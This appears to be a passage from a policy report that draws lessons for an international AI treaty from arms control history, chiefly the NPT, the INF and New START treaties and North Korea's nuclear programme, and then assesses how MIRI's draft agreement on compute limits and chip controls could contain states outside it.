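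Russia then used mines on a large scale in its invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 five members that border Russia gave formal notice that they were leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Their governments argued that a small army defending a long frontier could not give up a weapon that the likely attacker was free to use. The treaty delays withdrawal by a country at war until the war is over, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, a step the text does not provide for.

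The five countries had given up their mines without getting any restraint from Russia in return, which was acceptable to them while an invasion seemed unlikely. Cheating did not cause their withdrawals, and better inspection of members would not have prevented them. Scharre and Lamberth had warned in 2022 that other countries might look at Ukraine and reconsider.

But the withdrawals did not start a general exit. Russia, which had not joined the treaty, drove out some of the members it threatened most, but the great majority stayed. Most of those that stayed have no Russian army nearby, though Norway, which also borders Russia, was among them.

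In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a similar problem for an AI treaty, in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. Finke would let members withdraw in such extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about that long. Most treaties in an earlier study of 86 agreements require more notice. A short notice period protects members from outsiders but gives them less time to respond if their main rival withdraws.

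### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

The NPT has the best record of any treaty on a powerful weapon. When it took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have the bomb within a few decades, but today nine do. The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and most historians think Israel had its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed. North Korea is the only country that joined the NPT, left it and built the bomb. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran broke the treaty's inspection rules while members, but none had built a nuclear weapon by the end of 2025.

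It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. The forecasts of the 1960s partly reflected which countries could build a bomb, and many of those may never have wanted one. American promises to defend allies, which the Washington Free Beacon article credits, may explain restraint in West Germany, Japan and South Korea, but Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons research without such an alliance. The treaty cannot explain every case either, since Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes before they joined it.

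Nuclear weapons are also expensive and hard to build, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the NPT's success to that difficulty. They contrast the treaty with an agreement on missile technology that has struggled against the rapid spread of drones. Finally, the United States applied pressure in the 1970s by making South Korea and Taiwan choose between their secret nuclear projects and American support.

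Scharre and Lamberth write that people credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with rolling back or containing the nuclear ambitions of Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa. Several of these are poor examples of the treaty's effect. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Libya gave up its program after years of sanctions, and Iran faced sanctions, sabotage and air strikes.

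In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, so Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's record with other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join this one. After this adjustment, members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment can't capture everything a government privately intends, but the result is evidence against the view that the NPT merely recorded decisions states had already made.

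The rival explanations also overlap. When Washington pressured an ally, it could point to a promise that the ally had made or that nearly every other state was making. Inspectors supplied some of the evidence behind the sanctions. The NPT probably did a good deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but much of its strength came from alliances and threats outside the treaty.

### The end of the American and Russian treaties

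The 1987 INF Treaty required more than most arms agreements. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate.

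The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. Around 2008 Russia began testing a new cruise missile that the United States later judged to be of a banned type. American intelligence detected it without inspectors, but Russia did not return to compliance. It denied the charge and accused the United States of violations, including that some American armed drones were banned cruise missiles. According to HCSS's *Arms control and regimes*, the Trump administration proposed research on a new medium-range missile in early 2018, and the Pentagon was prepared to stop if Russia complied. Russia did not, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

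The United States left the INF Treaty partly because Russia had violated it and partly because China had never joined. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would have banned about 95% of China's missiles. Within weeks of leaving, the United States tested a type of missile the treaty had banned, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. In November 2024, Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025, Russia dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

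New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, and in 2023 it suspended its participation. But it continued to honour the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, and later offered to keep them for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump turned the offer down. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

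The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump said he wanted a wider deal that included China. American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump threatened to resume American testing. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) notes that, for the first time in over 50 years, the two largest nuclear powers have no agreed limits on their strategic weapons. It also cites an estimate that China's arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025.

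The treaties leave behind much smaller arsenals. In 1986 the Soviet Union had more than 40,000 warheads and the United States more than 20,000. By March 2025 Russia had 5,459 and the United States 5,177, according to figures in PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*. PBS credits the agreements for this combined fall of more than 80%. The end of the Cold War surely deserves much of the credit too, since in 1991 both governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Losing the limits still matters, because either country could take warheads out of storage and load them onto missiles it already has.

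### Do democracies look away?

Dodge argues that democratic leaders tolerate cheating because they become invested in their agreements. No government wants to tell voters that they have become less safe, so it plays down violations, and people who raise them look like alarmists. Germany, for example, began breaking the Versailles Treaty as soon as it signed, and the Allies did little to stop it.

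The aftermath of Pasechnik's defection strongly supports Dodge. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev over the germ weapons programme in 1990 but kept the matter private, partly to protect him and the nuclear talks. The INF case also fits to some extent, since Washington did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014, about six years after the first tests.

But these governments did respond to violations. In 1983, American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed such radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards. The Reagan administration complained publicly, stayed in the treaty, and later made the radar's removal a condition of a new agreement on long-range weapons. In 1989 the Soviets admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. Dodge herself cites the countermeasures that Washington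 announced in 2023 in response to Russia's violations of New START.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use the radar to argue that cheating need not ruin an agreement or prevent the next one, since the two countries concluded the INF Treaty during the dispute. They make the same argument about Soviet violations of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons. That example is weaker because the Senate never ratified SALT II, and Ronald Reagan cited Soviet cheating when he abandoned its limits in 1986.

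Staying in a violated treaty can also be sensible. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory, after complaining of Russian violations. Egel and Vaynman point out that by leaving, the United States lost information about Russian forces that it could share openly without exposing its spies. A government that stays in such a treaty may be timid, or it may have concluded that leaving would hurt it more than the violator.

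The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) applies the same 12 questions to four cases: Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. The cases help show how governments respond to violations, but all four involve a serious accusation, so they can't show how often democracies overlook violations. They also don't show that democracies in particular get stuck in bad treaties. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Dodge's claim is more convincing as a warning that democracies delay than as a rule that they never act.

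### Which agreements outlast a violator

Lippert distinguishes contracts between adversaries from treaties that set a rule for everyone. A state that gave up a weapon only because its rival did has good reason to leave when the rival cheats, but leaving a universal ban is often self-defeating. When Syria used poison gas after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, other countries had nothing to gain by making their own. Egel and Vaynman note that neither Syria's gas attacks nor North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT led many other states to do the same.

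A large membership does not guarantee that an agreement will hold, as the landmine withdrawals showed. The outcome depended on whether someone else's weapon gave a member a reason to want the same one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to sustain when one defection gives others an incentive to defect, and when many actors can obtain the technology.

An agreement between rivals can survive cheating if both still want the rest of it. Inspectors can establish what happened, but they can't make either side want to repair the agreement. By the late 1980s Gorbachev wanted cuts in nuclear weapons more than he wanted a radar, and Washington was also interested in cuts. In the INF dispute, Russia wanted its missile and the United States increasingly wanted missiles of its own to counter China, so neither had much reason to save the treaty. UNIDIR's *Monitoring,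 Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) similarly finds, from disputes under three US-Soviet treaties, that success often depended more on politics than on technique.

It also helps if members can punish a violation without ending the treaty. In most agreements between rivals, the main penalty is to respond with the same violation, which destroys the restraint the agreement was meant to protect. Egel and Vaynman prefer joint commissions for settling disputes, and sanctions that stop when the violator complies.

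An AI agreement between the United States and China would be a contract between rivals in Lippert's sense, even if many other countries signed it. If either rival secretly built a much more capable system, the other would have to decide whether to build one too. When the United States learned of the Soviet germ programme, it did not restart its own because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for anthrax. It would probably be much less willing to hold back if China secretly took the lead in AI, unless it had come to believe that such a system was too dangerous for anyone to build.

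## How North Korea left the nuclear treaty and withstood the response

North Korea joined the NPT, broke its rules, left it and built a nuclear arsenal, against the wishes of far stronger states. People who think a holdout would ruin an AI agreement can cite this case, although inspectors caught North Korea early, and it got the bomb mainly because other governments could not, or would not, do enough about what the inspectors had found.

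### From accession to the first test

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. According to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997), the Soviet Union had reportedly demanded this before it would supply nuclear power reactors. The reactors never arrived. (The DPRK is the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name, and the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

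A new member has 18 months to bring into force a safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. North Korea took more than six years. According to a chronology republished by ECWA USA, North Korea tied the agreement to the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea, which the United States announced in 1991. Meanwhile, North Korea started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and began building a plant that could extract plutonium from the used fuel.

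Inspections began in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, they soon showed that the plutonium and waste North Korea had declared did not match the agency's own analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection, which it had not used before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). North Korea refused again and gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

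A refusal alone would have been weak evidence of cheating, as Coe and Vaynman's model implies, but the IAEA also had its own measurements.

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel, in a way that kept inspectors from working out how long the fuel had been there and whether any plutonium was missing. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and calmed the crisis, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium facilities. In return it would get two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until the first was ready. Neither side kept all its promises:

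| Promise | What had happened by late 2002 |
|---|---|
| United States: arrange two reactors, the first by 2003 | Builders poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002; key parts were due in 2005 |
| United States: arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | Most of it came, often late |
| United States: move towards normal relations | Washington eased some sanctions but opened no embassy |
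| North Korea: freeze its plutonium facilities | It did so, with inspectors on site |
| North Korea: satisfy the IAEA about its past before key reactor parts arrived | After 17 rounds of talks, it would not even discuss the agency's plan of work |
| North Korea: respect the two Koreas' 1992 ban on uranium enrichment | It worked on enrichment in secret |

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium for weapons, which would give it a way to make a bomb without the frozen plants. North Korea denied saying so. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but analysts still disagree about how far the work had got by 2002.

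In December 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993. The other members issued no agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which expressed "concern" in April.

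In 2005, North Korea promised in talks with five other governments to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007 under a further deal, but that deal also broke down, and the last inspectors left in April 2009. North Korea tested five more bombs between 2009 and 2017.

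### The arsenal in 2026

Outsiders can only estimate how many warheads North Korea has, mostly from how much plutonium and enriched uranium it could have made. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it had about 60 in January 2026, with enough material for at least 90. The warhead estimate is double their institute's 2023 figure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*.

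Governments seldom give numbers, but two did in August. President Trump said North Korea had 57 weapons, and a day later South Korea's defence minister said it had 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The minister then said his figure came from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). A think tank's estimate is higher still (Jung, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, 2025).

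The arsenal is probably still growing. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un toured a new enrichment plant and said the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. This is his own claim, but the plant's layout matches a building the IAEA has been watching at Yongbyon, according to *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026).

### How the programme survived

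North Korea needed little from abroad to make plutonium. The Yongbyon reactor runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enriched fuel. Soviet specialists helped set up the site, but from 1979 North Korea built the reactor itself, along with plants to process uranium ore and make fuel rods. Export controls therefore could not easily stop the programme.

Enrichment was harder, but North Korea had a foreign supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken centrifuge designs from a European company in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He then sold the technology through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. His customers included Libya, Iran and North Korea, which was selling missiles to Pakistan at the time. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in 2006 that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.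 A bomb programme needs thousands, but engineers can learn a lot from a few working machines.

Western governments broke up the network after they intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003, but by then North Korea had its samples. Pakistan pardoned Khan and did not let foreign investigators question him. One leak in any system of export controls can do lasting damage if the buyer can copy what it gets.

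Bombing might have stopped the programme, but long before North Korea had nuclear weapons it could retaliate with devastating force, because Seoul is within range of its artillery. In 1994 American officials estimated that a war would cause more than half a million casualties among American and South Korean troops in the first three months. Israel, by contrast, bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, which could not retaliate on that scale. North Korea understood the value of this threat. It spoke of war in January 2003, when the Security Council seemed likely to consider sanctions (RFE/RL, 2003).

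Nuclear weapons have since added to this protection. American intelligence agencies judge that North Korea is investing in nuclear-capable forces partly to deter the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*.

China has partly protected North Korea from international pressure. It dislikes the nuclear programme, but most analysts think it worries more about a collapse that could send refugees across its border and bring American troops closer. China and Russia voted for all ten of the Security Council's main sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, but vetoed further sanctions in 2022. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade, and it has never restricted that trade severely enough, for long enough, to threaten the regime.

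### Russia's veto and the new monitors

From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions and reported to the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions. It also had a more immediate reason to dislike the panel, which was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for.

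The veto ended the panel but left the sanctions in force. The Security Council committee that oversees them still exists and amended an entry on its sanctions list in November 2026 (Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026)).

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work. Before publishing its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team gave 35 countries a chance to respond. The reports can also lead to new sanctions. After the latest one, the eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*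 (2026).

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) may well investigate as thoroughly as the old UN panel did, and nobody can veto its reports, but it lacks the UN's authority. The panel had Chinese and Russian members, so its findings were harder to dismiss as the work of North Korea's enemies. China and Russia, whose cooperation matters most, are not members of the MSMT, and North Korea calls it a "ghost group" backed by Washington (Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council for monitoring would share the old panel's weakness, since the United States and China each have a veto.

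### Coal, workers and stolen cryptocurrency

Sanctions have made North Korea poorer, but it has found new ways to earn money. A Seoul human rights group says that banned coal exports have rebounded through a shipping network spanning China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The government also sends workers abroad and keeps 80–90% of their wages. UN members were supposed to send all such workers home by the end of 2019, but the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, most of them in China. Some make military drones in Russia.

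North Korea now earns more from theft than from labour. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes how North Korean hackers pose as recruiters or investors, persuade employees to open infected files, and then move cryptocurrency into accounts they control. They often attack a cryptocurrency exchange's supplier instead of the exchange itself. In February 2025 they took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, and by September they had converted all of it into ordinary money.

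| Source of income | Period | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency theft | 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| Cryptocurrency theft | 2025 | More than $2 billion | US State Department |
| Workers abroad | 2025 | $450–800 million | MSMT |

The State Department's figure appears in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the private company TRM Labs, gives a much larger estimate for 2026, attributing $7.4 billion in thefts to North Korea, including one from the exchange Binance. That total is more than it counts for the previous nine years combined. North Korea won't be able to spend all of the money, because launderers take a share and companies can freeze some of the funds they trace.

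MSMT calculates that theft supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, which implies a total of roughly $3.6 billion. Theft and arms sales to Russia made up most of that total. North Korea probably earned more foreign currency that year than it did before the Security Council tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

This money also passes through other countries, so sanctions on North Korea depend on its neighbours' willingness to enforce them. MSMT found that North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder the money, and says its members had given China most of the relevant information in 2024.

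### What is known about North Korea's AI

The best evidence is of North Korean hackers using AI built by others. MSMT reports that two of the main hacking groups have obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that one of them has also obtained accounts for DeepSeek, a Chinese system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found North Korean users debugging code and researching hacking tools and cryptocurrency. Other North Koreans have used AI to invent false identities and apply for remote IT jobs.

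North Korea also does its own AI research, which goes back at least to a program called Eunbyul in 1998 (Kim, *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024). Its universities are setting up AI departments, and an image in The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* shows a North Korean researcher using ChatGPT. In 2025, the head of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said that it was sending researchers and students to Russia and elsewhere, but that sanctions were a serious obstacle to such cooperation (The Moscow Times, 2025).

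Other claims are less certain. In May 2026 state media reported a test of a cruise missile with AI guidance (The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026)). This may be true, since a small system that recognises targets needs little computing power, but the only evidence is the government's own statement. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that researchers suspect hackers now use AI to choose which companies to rob. North Korea might also get around its shortage of chips by renting computing power from foreign cloud companies, according to a study by the think tank 38 North described in hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*. That is an inference, and nobody has shown that it does so on a large scale.

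There is no good public evidence that North Korea has a large cluster of advanced AI chips or trained a model close to the best American or Chinese ones. Its thefts have given it enough money to try, so its main obstacle is probably getting the chips, which are much harder to steal or smuggle in quantity than cryptocurrency. For now, it is a threat mainly as a user of AI that others have built. An agreement that only limited the development of new systems would not address that threat.

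### Did a poor state beat the treaty?

On one reading, the treaty failed to contain North Korea. Inspectors found a discrepancy in the country's nuclear declaration within months of starting work, and the Security Council demanded compliance, but North Korea built the bomb anyway. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls the 2003 withdrawal a failure of global efforts to stop the country. In May 2026 Kim wrote the central place of nuclear weapons into the constitution (Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026)). If one of the poorest states in Asia could build the bomb despite this opposition, a richer one could presumably do it faster.

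Defenders of the treaty answer that North Korea took almost 21 years after joining to conduct its first nuclear test, and that sanctions badly hurt its economy. Its exports fell by more than 80% in 2018, after the toughest sanctions came in. Defenders add that no other country has left the treaty since.

The 21 years North Korea took to test a bomb after joining the treaty are weaker evidence for the treaty than they seem. For the first six and a half, North Korea was a member without inspections, and it used the time to build. About two and a half years of argument followed. The freeze then lasted eight years, and after it ended North Korea needed less than four years to carry out the test. Most of the delay that outsiders can plausibly claim to have caused came from the freeze, a separate bargain that Washington paid for. The treaty helped bring about that bargain, because its inspectors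 had exposed the problem and its rules gave other states grounds to object. But slow progress alone doesn't prove that the treaty worked. Pakistan, which never joined, took 26 years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test, although it could probably have tested one about a decade earlier.

The treaty's defenders have better evidence in the reactors North Korea never finished. When the freeze began, it was building two that together would have had fifty times the electrical capacity of the small one at Yongbyon. If it had finished them in the 1990s, it could have had a much bigger arsenal long before now.

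North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the treaty, but later and in smaller numbers than it might have otherwise. Whether the treaty counts as a failure depends on how much harm a single holdout can do. Other countries have lived with a North Korean bomb for 20 years because they can deter Kim from using it. Deterrence would not help if a holdout built a superintelligence it couldn't control, and a 21-year delay would help only as much as others had used it to learn about safety.

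### Why South Korea and Japan have stayed in

South Korea and Japan had the strongest reasons to follow North Korea out of the NPT. Both are within range of its missiles and have the money and skill to build a bomb.

The main reason they haven't is that the United States promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a bigger say in planning for this through a new Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT in return. The United States repeated the promise after the group met in June 2026, Davenport reports. In August South Korea's defence minister said the country had no plan to develop its own nuclear weapons.

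Leaving the treaty would also damage South Korea's economy. The country gets about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power and depends on imported fuel, which its suppliers could cut off. It also relies on foreign trade, so sanctions would hurt it far more than they hurt North Korea. In Japan, the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has kept public opinion against the bomb, and since 1967 governments have pledged not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.

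South Korea's restraint looks less secure than Japan's. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in 2023 that South Korea might build them if the North Korean threat grew. Japan has far less public support for a bomb but more of the material needed to make one. It owns over 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of which is stored in Britain and France.

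Both countries also have to wonder whether the United States would fight a nuclear war for them now that North Korea is testing missiles that could reach American cities. Trump said in August that he would meet Kim later in the year, and North Korea wants recognition as a nuclear state. If Trump granted that recognition, or withdrew American troops as part of a deal, many South Koreans would conclude that they had to protect themselves. Both countries have refrained from building nuclear weapons through six North Korean tests, but their restraint depends on an American promise to defend them, which a president could quickly weaken.

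This kind of reassurance might be harder to provide under an AI agreement. South Korea and Japan can do without the bomb because an ally has it. If every member gave up superintelligence, none could use it to protect the others from a holdout. They would have to stop the holdout before it built superintelligence, or hope that their existing weapons could still deter it.

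## How far a state or group outside an agreement could get on its own

North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but it did not undo the benefits of restraint by the countries that stayed in the NPT. A superintelligence that nobody could control might undo those benefits, even if only one state or group built it. The economist Scott Barrett explains the difference in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about goods that benefit every country. Some of these goods depend on total effort. If 99 of 100 equal polluters cut their emissions, the world still gets 99% of the full cut. Others depend on the weakest participant. Clearing smallpox from 99 countries out of 100 would have left all of them exposed, because it could spread back from the remaining one. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977.

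If any uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, containing AI is like eradicating smallpox, because one failure anywhere is enough to defeat the effort. If 20 states could build a superintelligence and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all 20 would hold back is only 36%. But while smallpox survived longest where health services were weak, superintelligence would probably come from the strongest outsider, because most countries have nowhere near the means to build it. If a coalition could cut the number of capable states from 20 to three, the chance that all of them would hold back would rise to 86%, even if each state's chance stayed at 95%.

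### Bombs, pathogens and AI models

North Korea needed a reactor and centrifuges to make material for its bombs. A dangerous pathogen may need much less equipment. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. In biology, skill is scarcer than equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed, and it used nerve gas for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

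Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, has something in common with both:

| | Nuclear weapon | Engineered pathogen | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcest input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Skilled people | Advanced chips and skilled people |
| Scale of the work | Industrial plants, usually for years | A laboratory | A large data centre, for months |
| Making a second one | Takes as much material again | The organism reproduces | Takes seconds, by copying a file |

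Until someone has trained a dangerous model, a holdout needs an industrial project to build one, which others can see and obstruct, as they can a nuclear weapons program. Once such a model exists, the holdout may need only a copy of it. Holdouts are therefore much easier to contain if the agreement starts early enough, and Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for stopping development before dangerous systems exist.

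### The agreement MIRI drafted

Scher and colleagues work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think a smaller group would not be enough. If only the United States paused, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nothing was enforced elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

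The main limits are on the number of operations in a training run. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training uses 40% of that capacity, the limits work out as follows:

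| Size of training run | Significance | H100s needed to finish in three months | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts | 3 | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ | The ban starts | 320 | 5 years |
| 10²⁶ | A hundred times the banned size | 32,000 | 500 years |

So an unregistered cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the level at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues set the limits low on purpose, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft agreement would allow.

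An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gives members 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. It also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for training new ones.

Limits on training alone would slowly stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. The draft therefore bans research that leads to more capable general AI or that makes violations harder to detect, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so few that governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers.

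Under the draft, countries outside the coalition would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. In a later defence of the draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds a "do-not-assist" rule, which would bar members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching, hosting or equipping banned research anywhere, so a scientist could not escape the ban by moving abroad. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would respond with escalating countermeasures, from sanctions to destroying its hardware.

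### Could a coalition starve outsiders of chips?

MIRI's team makes a good case that no outsider could make its own advanced chips soon. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to etch the tiny transistors. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. A country outside the coalition would have to replace all of these suppliers.

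China has been trying to build AI computing capacity on its own. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even a very capable country can remain far behind, but chip controls have not stopped China from building something substantial. MIRI's plan needs China inside the coalition. If China stayed out, the same controls would slow it down but not stop it.

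The chips that already exist are a bigger problem than new factories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that computing capacity equal to about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of it. The 32,000 H100s in the table are 0.2% of that total. The stock is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, one supplier, Broadcom, shipped chips equal to another 2 million H100s.

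MIRI's team accepts that countries with large numbers of chips have to join, and expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. It adds that an outsider's stock would shrink as chips wore out, but this would happen slowly. If a tenth of an outsider's chips failed every year, it would still have 59% of them after five years. If its algorithms also became twice as efficient each year, the remaining chips could then do as much as 19 times the original stock could have done with the original algorithms.

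A holdout could also smuggle in chips. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were as powerful as H100s, they could handle four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. But China has a huge electronics industry that buys from smugglers, and its government had no wish to stop them. A small country would find it harder to hide purchases on this scale, particularly if China were helping to look for them.

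A holdout might also rent computing power. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, which would cost $140–210 million at $2–3 an hour. That is no more than about a tenth of the value of the cryptocurrency that North Korea stole in 2025, although experiments and failed attempts would add to the cost. Cost is therefore a weak barrier, and members would have to check who was using their data centres as well as where the chips were. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor what every large cluster in the coalition does, including work for remote customers.

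All of this suggests that a coalition with both superpowers could keep a poor, isolated state far below the frontier, but would have much more trouble holding back a rich country that already had a few tens of thousands of chips when the agreement began.

### How quickly better algorithms could close the gap

A holdout that can't get more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, and the holdout has 1/*K* of what it needs today, it catches up in

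log *K* / log *g* years.

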